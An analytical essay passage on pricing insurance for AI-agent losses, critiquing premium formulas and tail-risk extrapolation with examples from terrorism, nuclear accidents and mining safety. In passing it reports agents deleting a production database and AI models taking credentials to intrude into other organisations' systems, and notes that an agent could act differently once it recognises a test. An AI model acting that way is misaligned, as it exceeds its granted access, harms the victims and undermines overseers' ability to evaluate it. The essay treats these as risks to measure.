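In a worked example, an agent repairs code that reads dates and then runs a migration on a production database. Only two of its ten actions change anything. The code edit scores 0.08, and the migration, which overwrites live records without a trial run, scores 0.62. This gives R = 0.29 and a loss probability p of 22 percent. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453, and with λ = 0.3 the premium is $12,324.

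That calculation departs from the formula by using only the worst action for the second part of R. A fifth of ten actions is two, and averaging the worst two lowers R to 0.18, p to 13 percent and the expected loss to about $3,800.

The default probabilities are also far too high for routine work. A trace that contains only file reads has R = 0 and therefore a 4.7 percent chance of a claim. In the scenario for financial tasks, 15 percent of tasks lead to a claim, and the average claim is $501,000, so the expected loss is about $75,000 per task. A company that ran a thousand such tasks a year would expect to lose about $75 million. Xu and colleagues say that their figures are not final insurance rates and that users can replace each assumption.

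### What the pricing results measure

The main test used a synthetic portfolio of 5,000 episodes, simulated five times. A flat premium for the product differed from the true expected loss by $17,700 on average, compared with $569 for the trace-based premium.

The true losses in this test are closely linked to the pricing formula, though they don't come directly from it. For each episode, the simulator draws a hidden failure probability and multiplies it by the average severity for that type of task to get the true expected loss. It then creates most of the action scores by adding a little random noise to the same probability. The pricing method's inputs are therefore mostly derived from the value it is meant to estimate, and its estimates of p have a rank correlation of 0.948 with the hidden values. Much of the flat premium's error comes from mixing financial tasks with document tasks, which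 an insurer could separate using an application form.

The method also had much lower pricing errors than a flat premium on 1,000 real traces from SWE-smith, a collection of coding-agent runs. This test is more directly circular. Nobody knows what those runs would have cost a customer, so the labelling rules calculate the losses from the trace score and an invented customer profile, both of which the pricing method also uses. The errors were 69 to 99.6 percent lower even for types of customer left out of the calibration, but this shows only that the method can reproduce the losses the rules calculate for a new profile.

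A better test of the risk score is whether it can identify failed runs. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen failed run has a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. On 5,000 SWE-smith runs, the risk model reached 0.637, compared with 0.676 for a neural network trained on the sequence of tool calls. The score is therefore a weak predictor of whether the agent solved the coding problem, which is different from whether anybody lost money.

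Even 0.637 is hard to reconcile with the formula. The paper reports an AUC of 0.548 for R alone, and fitting the S-curve's two parameters cannot raise that to 0.637, because turning R into p with the curve either keeps the runs in the same order or exactly reverses it. The better model must use the scores in some way that the formula for p doesn't include. In a small test on customer service tasks, the relationship could reverse, because agents sometimes failed when a policy stopped them from acting.

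The expert review gives limited support to the labels. An expert accepted 295 of 300 suggested labels unchanged, but had seen the suggestions first, which makes agreement more likely. In the reviewed file, the reasoning about losses is marked as fully convincing in 53.7 percent of cases and at least partly convincing in the rest. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the review does not confirm the size of the losses. They took their severities from scenarios and checked the scale against 31 public events, ranging from an $812 chatbot dispute to a $2.3 billion cyberattack.

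The reported 72 percent cut in expected shortfall (the average loss in the worst 5 percent of cases) on the real traces has a similar weakness. The policy sends a run for review or to a sandbox, a closed-off test environment, whenever the expected saving exceeds the cost. It intervenes in 18.8 percent of runs and lowers expected shortfall to about $3,100. However, nobody reran the agents with a reviewer present. The method assumes that intervention would prevent a certain share of each loss, and the size of the cut depends heavily on that assumption. The result is more useful for comparing policies. A simple rule that stopped every dangerous type of tool intervened more often, in 25.7 percent of runs, and left a higher expected shortfall of about $5,000.

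### Whether the premium covers the claims

With λ = 0.3, the trace-based premiums covered claims and administrative costs in only 23.8 percent of simulated portfolios. Raising λ to 1 increased this to 79.8 percent but deterred more buyers. Xu and colleagues conclude that the premium must include more capital for tail losses. But a premium above the true expected loss should cover independent claims more than half the time, because a few very bad outcomes pull the average above the typical total. So the loss estimates were probably too low, or the customers who bought insurance were riskier than average.

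The comparison premium did worse, covering costs in at most 4.5 percent of portfolios. Xu and colleagues modelled it on *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a standard for holding an agent's fee in escrow until somebody verifies the work. If a customer must hand over money before the result is known, the standard lets an underwriter promise compensation and demand collateral from the agent's provider. It leaves outside models to estimate losses and set the premium, so the poor result reflects the formula Xu and colleagues chose for the comparison.

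They also prove a theorem about how many episodes an insurer needs before trace-based prices beat flat ones. The theorem assumes that episodes are independent and identically distributed, and that no loss exceeds some bound M. The independence assumption leaves out accumulation risk. The bound suits an insurer's payments, which have a limit, but not the total harm from a heavy-tailed risk. The required number of episodes grows with the fourth power of M, so raising the limit tenfold requires 10,000 times as many episodes if the useful differences between customers stay the same.

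### Formulas without loss figures

Trout and colleagues offer a simpler formula, which they call schematic:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) / (1 − profit margin)

The first three terms give the expected loss. The next two adjust it for the agent's design and the industry that uses it, and the last adds a charge for accumulation risk.

With a model provider's usage data, an insurer could measure exposure well today but would have only rough estimates of severity and probability. An insurer can partly observe the system factor by checking an agent's permissions and safeguards, but nobody has the claims data needed to calculate the right discount. Trout and colleagues cite discounts that insurers give for other risks, of up to 40 percent in nuclear insurance and 25 percent in cyber insurance. The sector factor is a judgement for now, and Trout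 and colleagues consider accumulation the least certain term.

Multiplying the factors can also count the same information twice. Suppose a safeguard halves an agent's failures in testing, which halves the probability term. If the insurer then gives a 25 percent discount for the safeguard, the premium falls by 62.5 percent although the risk fell by only 50 percent. The sector factor causes the same double counting if the severity data already come from that sector.

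The cost of a shared fault also does not rise in proportion to expected losses. In the earlier example with 1,000 customers, the expected loss was $10,500 per customer and the capital for a shared fault cost another $40,000, which implies an accumulation factor of almost 5. If better backups halved the ordinary losses but did not reduce the cost of the shared fault, the factor would have to rise to nearly 9.

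*Insurance of Agentic AI* (Zhu, 2026) proposes five layers of evidence for underwriting: an inventory of what each agent does, an assessment of its controls, a library of loss scenarios, severities from related insurance claims, and a map of shared suppliers. The paper contains no premium formula or loss figures. Its most useful contribution to pricing is its emphasis on how much authority an agent has. The same model is a modest risk as a supervised drafting tool but a much larger one if it can approve payments or change production systems, even at a company with the same revenue.

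Zhu also drafts policy clauses that would keep these inputs current. One limits cover to listed agents with listed tools and permissions. Another requires customers to tell the insurer if they remove an approval step or greatly increase the number of transactions. These clauses would prevent a customer from insuring a drafting assistant and later giving it access to the company's bank account while paying the same premium.

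### A simulated market with every number filled in

In *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure*, Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2026) give a number for every input. They simulated 300 firms over 300 days, using the language model Qwen3-8B to decide whether each firm would adopt AI and buy insurance. They based the losses on 68,058 sandbox runs in which an agent did office tasks such as cleaning up files, updating records and drafting emails. A program checked each run for mistakes and rule violations.

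The agents' mistakes are therefore observed, but their costs are not. Fixed rules turn each mistake into a dollar loss, which the model then multiplies by 3.35, by 0.70, and by further factors for the supplier and the firm. Another multiplier applies to the most dangerous runs:

1 + 12 × [(z − 0.25)/0.75]²

where z is the highest risk score among the firm's tasks. The multiplier is 1 for scores up to 0.25 and reaches 13 at the maximum score of 1. The tail thus depends on constants that the researchers chose to fit losses to the size of the simulated firms.

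The insurers set premiums from recent average losses, a stress loss and expenses, then multiply the result by several loadings, including one of 2.95 that applies to every policy. The largest insurer's standard contract pays about 62 percent of an eligible loss, up to 24 percent of the firm's assets. Over the simulation, premiums came to $7.8 million and claims to $4.7 million. If the same policies had sold without the 2.95 loading, premiums would have been about $2.6 million, less than the claims, so the insurers' surplus depends on that loading.

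Insurance also reduced the average number of bankrupt firms from 4.33 to 1.33 across three pairs of simulations. This illustrates how cover can help a firm survive a large loss, but not what the cover should cost, because both versions of the market use the same invented losses.

### Pricing one deployment

The example below prices a policy for an invented company that makes payroll software and lets a coding agent work on its live systems. The last column shows where a real insurer would get each figure.

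| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks a year | 400,000 | Observed: provider's usage data |
| Tasks with a command that can delete or overwrite live data | 1 in 100 | Observed: agent traces |
| Such commands that are wrong and take effect | 1 in 500 | Borrowed: 10 errors in 5,000 tests |
| Wrong commands that cost at least $10,000 | 1 in 4 | Borrowed: outages caused by staff |
| Spread of costs from $10,000 to $100,000 | Pareto, α = 1.2 | Borrowed: outages caused by staff |
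| Spread of costs above $100,000 | Pareto, α = 1.2 | Assumed |
| Extra capital for shared faults | $125,000 at 8% a year | Assumed |
| Expenses and profit | 30% of the premium | Observed: insurer's accounts |

The first four rows give two events a year that cost at least $10,000. The policy pays the part of each event's cost between $25,000 and $1 million. For each dollar in that range, the insurer pays only if the cost is higher, so the expected payment per event is the sum of those probabilities:

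∫ P(X > x) dx, from x = $25,000 to x = $1 million

This comes to about $21,700 per event, or $43,400 a year for two events. Adding $10,000 for the cost of capital and dividing by 0.7 gives an annual premium of about $76,000.

The next table changes only the assumed tail above $100,000.

| Tail above $100,000 | Insurer's expected yearly payment | Expected yearly losses above $1 million per event | Total expected yearly harm |
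|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1.6 | $36,000 | $5,000 | $78,000 |
| α = 1.2 | $43,000 | $40,000 | $120,000 |
| α = 0.8, no loss above $1 billion | $57,000 | $298,000 | $392,000 |
| α = 0.8, no upper limit | $57,000 | infinite | infinite |

The insurer's expected payment rises by about 60 percent from the first row to the last, while the total expected harm rises from $78,000 to infinity. The premium would range only from about $66,000 to $96,000. An insurer could charge $90,000 and probably make money without knowing whether the customer's expected loss was finite.

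Frequency matters more for this premium than the tail does. With ten errors in 5,000 tests, the 95 percent interval for the error rate runs from about half the estimate to nearly twice it, so the expected payment could be between $21,000 and $80,000 even if α is exactly 1.2. More tests would narrow that range, but the insurer would still have to assume that the agent fails as often in real use as in testing.

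### What the limit hides

The limit provides this stability. A deductible can reduce it by removing small losses, which are the easiest to estimate, so that the insurer's payment depends more on the tail. Raising the deductible in the example to $100,000 lowers the expected payment to between $16,000 and $37,000, but the highest figure is then 2.3 times the lowest, up from 1.6 times. Without a limit, the expected payment for α = 0.8 is infinite at any deductible. With the original deductible and a $10 million limit, the expected payment ranges from $40,000 to $116,000.

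The same effect appears in the financial scenario of Xu and colleagues, which uses a lognormal severity with σ = 1.5 and has an expected loss of about $75,000 per task. A $2,000 deductible and a $500,000 cap reduce the expected claim to $33,800. If σ is really 2 and the median is unchanged, the expected loss rises to about $180,000, but the expected claim only to about $35,000. The two expected claims are unusually close because a higher σ also makes many losses smaller, which partly offsets the more frequent payments at the cap.

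The insurer can't fully detect such an error from its claims either, because payments are censored at the limit. Suppose 1,000 companies like the payroll firm buy the policy. About eight losses a year exceed $1 million if α is 1.2, and about 20 do if α is 0.8. The insurer could tell these cases apart within a few years and adjust its price, but it still couldn't learn from its payments how losses above the limit are distributed.

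## Whether frequent mishaps can predict rare catastrophes

A policy limit lets an insurer price its own share of the risk without knowing how large losses can get. Governments and the public have no such limit. To estimate how often AI agents will cause a catastrophe of a kind that has never happened, an analyst has to extrapolate from smaller events. That inference needs four premises:

1. Small and large losses come from the same process.
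2. The tail keeps its shape beyond the largest recorded loss.
3. The process stays the same over the period of the forecast.
4. All losses fit on one scale.

In the Pareto portfolio, with 100 events a year, a $10,000 minimum and α = 1.2, extrapolation gives a loss above $10 billion about once in 160,000 years. Suppose that a separate mechanism, unrelated to ordinary mishaps, also causes a $10 billion loss once in 1,000 years. It would add $10 million to the expected annual loss of $6 million, but ten years of records would almost certainly contain no losses from it, as with the shared fault in the earlier example.

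### Estimating one attack from thousands of smaller ones

Research on terrorism offers the best case for extrapolation. In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2013) used other attacks to estimate how likely one as large as that of 11 September 2001 had been. They started with 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007 and removed the attack on New York, which killed 2,749 people in their data. The largest remaining attack killed about 500.

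They then drew a random sample of the same size from the remaining attacks, allowing repeats, and fitted a curve to those that killed at least 10 people. From the curve they calculated the chance that at least one attack would kill 2,749 or more. They repeated this 10,000 times and averaged the results to account for sampling error. They could not tell from statistical tests which of three types of curve fit best, so they reported results for all three. They also made forecasts for 2012 to 2021 under three assumptions about the number of deadly attacks.

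| Curve | Chance over 1968–2007 | Forecast, 400 attacks a year | Forecast, 2,000 a year | Forecast, 10,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law (α about 1.4) | 30% | 12% | 46% | 94% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 7% | 31% | 82% |
| Lognormal | 11% | 4% | 19% | 64% |

When Clauset and Woodard estimated the start of the tail from the data, their power-law estimate rose to 35 percent, with a 90 percent interval from 18 to 67 percent. They conclude that the attack was not an outlier and that large and small attacks may come from much the same processes.

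The estimates are compatible with a single process but don't establish one, because an event with a chance of 11 to 35 percent under one process could also have come from another, and one event isn't enough to tell which. Pooling the weapon types also lowered the estimate, which rose from 30 to 56 percent when Clauset and Woodard fitted a separate curve for each type and combined them.

The forecasts depend heavily on the number of attacks, which rose from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, mostly because of the conflicts in Iraq and Afghanistan. In this model, every additional roadside bomb in those wars raises the estimated probability of another attack as deadly as 11 September, which is reasonable only if the same process produces both. According to *Editorial* (Paddock, 2013), researchers who discussed the study questioned whether terrorist attacks are independent and identically distributed.

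Clauset and Woodard also extrapolated only a short way, to an attack less than six times as deadly as the next largest. Using $10 million agent incidents to predict $10 billion ones means extrapolating a thousandfold. The Pareto and lognormal curves described earlier have the same median and 99th percentile, but their probabilities of a loss above $10 billion differ by a factor of about 40 trillion.

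Even the correct curve would not remove the problem. *Data and uncertainty in extreme risks* (2017) shows that, for Pareto models with a finite mean, N observations are generally too few to estimate expected shortfall for probabilities below c/N, where c is a constant. If c is near 1, a file of 1,000 losses supports estimates down to about one event in 1,000. The once-in-1,000-years loss in the example portfolio is one event in 100,000, about 100 times rarer.

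### Nuclear accidents beyond the curve

Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, reached a different conclusion about nuclear power. They collected 174 accidents and measured each by its cost in dollars and by the radiation it released, on a scale that rises one point for every tenfold increase. Releases that score between 2 and 5 follow a power law. None scores between 5 and 7, but four (Kyshtym, Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima) score between 7 and 8.

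"Dragon kings" are extreme events that do not belong to the same distribution as smaller ones. In a nuclear reactor, one possible mechanism is that, past some threshold, each failure triggers others until nobody can control the reactor. A curve fitted to small radioactive releases would contain no information about that threshold.

This evidence is suggestive, but it rests on only 15 releases that scored above 3.5, where the fit begins. The fitted curve predicts that about one of them would score above 7, and four did. But the slope is so uncertain that a value one standard error lower predicts three or four. A formal test favoured a separate group of extreme releases, with a p-value of 0.04. The evidence is weaker when accidents are measured in dollars, with p-values of around 0.1 for the three costliest. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) concludes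 that the largest accidents are dragon kings, but acknowledges that its tests lose power on the 20 costliest.

Nuclear losses show more clearly the danger of extrapolating from smaller accidents. Among accidents that cost more than $20 million, the median cost fell from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterward, but the tail went from thin to extremely heavy, with α around 0.55. Anyone relying on the pre-1980 pattern would have thought a loss the size of Fukushima's, roughly $166 billion, practically impossible. Wheatley and colleagues suggest that the reforms after Three Mile Island suppressed moderate accidents but not extreme ones, although the median may also have fallen because operators began to report more small events.

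The frequency of incidents can change while their severity distribution stays stable. The yearly number of terrorist attacks rose twentyfold, but the share that killed at least 10 people stayed near 8 percent. For nuclear accidents, frequency fell and the tail of the severity distribution also changed shape. AI agents change within months, so an analyst can't assume that either the frequency or the severity distribution of their incidents will stay stable.

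### Heinrich's triangle

Safety engineers have argued about the link between minor and serious accidents since 1931, when Herbert Heinrich published *Industrial Accident Prevention*. He estimated that of every 330 accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause a minor injury and one causes a major injury. Many safety managers concluded that preventing minor accidents would reduce serious ones in proportion.

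Manuele (2011), in *Reviewing Heinrich*, calls this a myth. He could not find Heinrich's data, and neither could a co-author on the fifth edition of Heinrich's book. In the first edition, Heinrich wrote that the 330 accidents all had the same cause. By the third, he described them as "of the same kind and involving the same person", and he never explained the change. He counted any case reported to an insurer or the state as a "major injury", so the triangle doesn't extend to disasters. Manuele also cites US workers' compensation data from 1999 to 2003, in which claims above $50,000 fell only about a fifth as much as claims below $2,000.

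In 2005, an explosion at the oil company BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured more than 170. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) found that before the explosion, the company had mistakenly taken falling injury rates as evidence that it was controlling the risk of major accidents. Those rates mostly reflect hazards such as slips, falls and vehicle accidents, while explosions result from problems such as corrosion, excess pressure and faulty alarms.

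The best evidence in Heinrich's favour comes from US mines. *Heinrich Revisited* (Moore, Yorio and colleagues, 2020) followed 27,466 mines over 13 years to see whether minor events in one year predicted deaths at the same mine in the next. Each additional near miss raised the probability of a fatal event by 8 percent, and each permanently disabling injury multiplied it by 6.6. Much of this reflects size, since larger mines have more accidents of every kind. Adjusting for hours worked reduced these effects to increases of 2 percent and 37 percent, and injuries of intermediate severity no longer had a significant effect. *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) found that whether the triangle appears depends on how researchers define the levels of severity.

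The causes of near misses and deaths were also very different:

| Cause | Share of near misses | Share of deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Roof falls | 73% | 9% |
| Hoisting | 14% | not in the top ten |
| Powered haulage | 0.4% | 29% |
| Machinery | not in the top ten | 19% |

Reporting rules explain part of this difference. Mines must report an unplanned roof fall even if it hurts nobody, but they don't have to report a truck that narrowly misses a miner. A database of AI near misses would have the same bias if developers had to report some harmless failures and not others.

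Minor events can therefore help to identify the more dangerous sites, but not to estimate the rate of disasters. But Manuele says frequent accidents may predict severe ones if they involve a source of high energy, such as heavy mobile equipment. For AI agents, the nearest equivalent of energy is permission. A harmless mistake by an agent with permission to change a bank's payment system is better evidence about the risk of catastrophe than many incidents in which an agent loses a draft.

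### A deleted database and a disabled power grid

Deleting a database and disabling a power grid differ in mechanism as well as size. The PocketOS deletion took one agent, one token with excessive permissions and one command. To cause a long blackout, an agent would probably have to enter an operator's network, reach the systems that control physical equipment, and defeat the protections that stop faults from spreading. It would also have to keep causing damage while engineers tried to stop it. Data on more database deletions, even a thousand of them, would provide almost no evidence about most of these steps.

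The two events still have some causes in common. Excessive permissions could contribute to both, and so could a model mistakenly treating a live system as a test environment. One way to judge the overlap is to check which safeguards would help prevent both. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions would not protect a power grid, but narrower permissions would help in both cases.

Anthropic's intrusion incidents are more relevant to a grid than any deletion, because the models took credentials and entered other organisations' systems. New abilities can also make new kinds of harm possible. Trout and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic unveiled in April 2026, could independently find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser. Mishaps caused by models without that ability are poor evidence about models that have it. Trout and colleagues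 do not extrapolate from ordinary losses to the collapse of critical infrastructure or a loss of control over AI. They propose separate arrangements for such risks, which could include a mutual insurer owned by the leading model developers.

Extrapolation can also overstate the risk. If an agent can reach only one small firm's files, its worst possible mistake would cause only a modest loss. Adding thousands of mistakes by such agents to the records would raise the forecast number of catastrophes, even though none of those mistakes could have become a catastrophe.

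### Upper limits on loss

As the earlier example with α = 0.8 showed, an upper limit makes the expected loss finite but can also determine its size. If losses follow a Pareto distribution with minimum m, and no loss can exceed L, the average is

E[X] = m × α/(1 − α) × [(L/m)^(1 − α) − 1] / [1 − (m/L)^α]

The table shows the average cost of one event with a $10,000 minimum.

| Largest possible loss | α = 1.2 | α = 0.9 | α = 0.6 |
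|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $54,000 | $195,000 | $1.5 million |
| $100 billion | $58,000 | $361,000 | $9.4 million |
| $100 trillion | $59,000 | $810,000 | $150 million |

When α is 1.2, the limit on loss size has little effect on the average loss. Raising the limit from $1 billion to $100 trillion quadruples the average when α is 0.9, and increases it a hundredfold when α is 0.6, as in some studies of cyber losses. Loss records are little help in choosing the limit, because with α = 0.9 and 100 events a year, a portfolio with the $100 trillion limit would have a loss above $1 billion only about once in 316 years.

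Wheatley and colleagues had the same difficulty with nuclear accidents. They put the expected loss at about $1.5 billion a year worldwide if Fukushima was the largest accident possible, and at $5.5 billion if the limit was ten times higher, although their formula with α = 0.55 gives closer to $4 billion for the higher limit. They saw no sign in the data that losses had reached a maximum. They noted that an accident near New York or Zurich could cost tens of trillions of dollars if it made the city uninhabitable.

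Some limits on losses have a firmer basis. An insurer can rely on its policy limit, and a developer cannot pay more than it owns, but neither limit reduces the harm to everyone else. Engineers can limit the loss from a single deployment, for example by preventing an agent from paying out more than $50,000 a day. But if a shared fault affected 100,000 such agents on the same day, the combined loss could still reach $5 billion.

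Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, introduced the "dual" distribution described earlier, which avoids the sharp edge that a simple cut-off at L creates. They convert each loss X into

Z = m − L × ln[(L − X)/(L − m)]

For losses far below L, Z is almost equal to X. As X approaches L, Z grows without bound. With a limit L of $1 trillion, a $10 million loss hardly changes, a $500 billion loss becomes $693 billion, and a $999 billion loss becomes $6.9 trillion.

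The conversion removes the abrupt cut-off at L, but the analyst still has to choose L. If Z follows the Pareto distribution with α = 0.9, the average loss is about $211,000 for a $1 billion limit and $861,000 for a $100 trillion limit. That is a fourfold difference, whereas using the conversion instead of a simple cut-off changes the average by less than 10 percent. The world's population is a natural limit for war deaths, one of the uses that Taleb and Cirillo suggest, but financial losses from AI agents have no equally obvious limit.

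### Deaths and irreversible harm

An insurer has good reason to measure every loss in money, because it pays claims in money. A regulator also needs a common scale to compare a safeguard that prevents outages with one that prevents deaths. Wheatley and colleagues added $6 million per death to the other costs of an accident. That figure was at the lower end of the values that US agencies used.

The ranking of events depends on how severity is measured. Three Mile Island and Kyshtym were among the four largest radiation releases, but their financial damage was not proportional to the radiation released. Even in dollars, the size of a loss depends on which indirect effects the analyst includes. Trout and colleagues warn that an AI catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage could erase several trillion dollars of output if it set off an economic slowdown.

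Moral judgements can also change the tail index of harm, even when the events are the same. Suppose the number of deaths per event follows a power law with α = 1.2. If a society considers ten times as many deaths to be ten times as bad, α for harm is also 1.2 and the average harm is finite. If it considers each tenfold increase in deaths to be twenty times as bad, α for harm falls to 0.92 and the average becomes infinite.

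A price per death reflects what people will give up to reduce small risks to individual lives while an economy with many survivors carries on, so it doesn't measure the loss of a whole population. At $6 million each, eight billion deaths would come to $48 quadrillion, or 480 times the highest limit in the table above.

Using an expected yearly loss also assumes that good years can offset a terrible one. A company that restores its database can keep paying premiums, but human extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI would leave no later years to offset the loss, and compensation would be useless. An analyst could avoid some of these problems by estimating separate curves for money and deaths. Clauset and Woodard, for example, counted only deaths. But each curve would then be estimated from fewer events, and there might be none for irreversible catastrophes.

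### Accident-precursor analysis

Instead of extending a curve, an analyst can ask how close each near miss came to a catastrophe. If c is the chance that a given near miss would have become one, then

catastrophes per year = near misses per year × average c

If there are 20 near misses a year and each has a 1-in-5,000 chance of becoming a catastrophe, the expected rate is 20/5,000 a year, or one catastrophe every 250 years. Without near-miss data, an analyst would need 750 years with no catastrophe to conclude with 95 percent confidence that the rate is no higher than that.

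The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used this approach for decades. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) traces its programme to the summer of 1979, shortly after Three Mile Island. A 1978 review had recommended studying potential precursors of serious accidents. The programme mainly aimed to measure the combined risk from all operating plants rather than the risk at each one.

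NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains how the program identifies precursors. Plants must report certain failures, and an initial screening removes about 85 percent of the reports. For the rest, analysts may use a risk model of the specific plant to calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would also have failed, damaging the reactor core. An event generally counts as a precursor if that chance is at least one in a million. If equipment was broken but nothing else had gone wrong, analysts calculate how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted.

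In 2024, plants filed 165 reports, and the NRC identified ten precursors. In one of them, a reactor at the South Texas plant lost its outside power supply, shut down automatically and started its emergency generators. The estimated chance of core damage was 4 in a million. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) reports 74 precursors over ten years, but two of them accounted for about 65 percent of the total risk.

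A few events can therefore dominate this method's estimate as well. If all 20 near misses have a 1-in-5,000 chance of becoming a catastrophe, the expected interval between catastrophes is 250 years. If one of them has a 1-in-100 chance instead, the interval falls to 72 years. The method doesn't require a tail index, but the analyst has to defend a conditional probability for every near miss.

Safeguards can fail together, as with open permissions and missing backups in the earlier example. Suppose the 1-in-5,000 chance comes from multiplying the failure rates of three safeguards: 1 in 10, 1 in 20 and 1 in 25. If the second fails 1 time in 4 when the first has failed, the expected interval falls from 250 years to 50.

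Nuclear experience suggests that such calculations tend to be too optimistic. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) found that safety analysis greatly underestimates the losses from nuclear incidents, and Wheatley and colleagues say that almost all statistical studies of past accidents agree. Specialists reply that the method is sound but that many analyses cover only normal operation or failures that begin inside the plant. Even if they are right, an analysis that omits a cause of accidents, such as a flood, gives too low an estimate.

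### What precursor analysis would require for agents

For AI agents, analysts would first have to define the catastrophe as precisely as the NRC defines core damage. They would also need reports of near misses, a model of each system's safeguards, and a probability that each remaining safeguard would fail. Reactors change slowly enough for the NRC to maintain a risk model of each plant, but a company can change its agent's model, permissions and tools within a week.

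The example below assumes four intrusions by agents in a year, roughly the number that Anthropic disclosed, and uses a long regional blackout as the catastrophe. Its probabilities are invented.

| Step, given the one before | Lower guess | Higher guess |
|---|---|---|
| The victim is an electricity operator | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| The agent reaches the control systems | 1 in 50 | 1 in 5 |
| It causes a long regional blackout | 1 in 20 | 1 in 4 |
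| Expected interval with four intrusions a year | 25,000 years | 500 years |

Analysts could narrow some of these ranges with an experiment that is impossible at a reactor: copying the agent's environment at the moment of a near miss and rerunning the agent from that point thousands of times. If none of 10,000 reruns ended in a catastrophe, the 95 percent upper bound on the chance of a catastrophe from that point would be 3 in 10,000, provided the copy was realistic and the agent did not behave differently because it recognised a test. Reruns could not show whether engineers would notice the intrusion in time, or whether the operator's backup equipment would work.

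Analysts can also check their estimates for the earlier safeguards against later records. If each of 20 near misses a year has a 1-in-10 chance of getting past the next safeguard, about two a year should do so, and ten in one year would show the estimate was wrong. Analysts will have far fewer observations for the last safeguard, because every failure there is a catastrophe.
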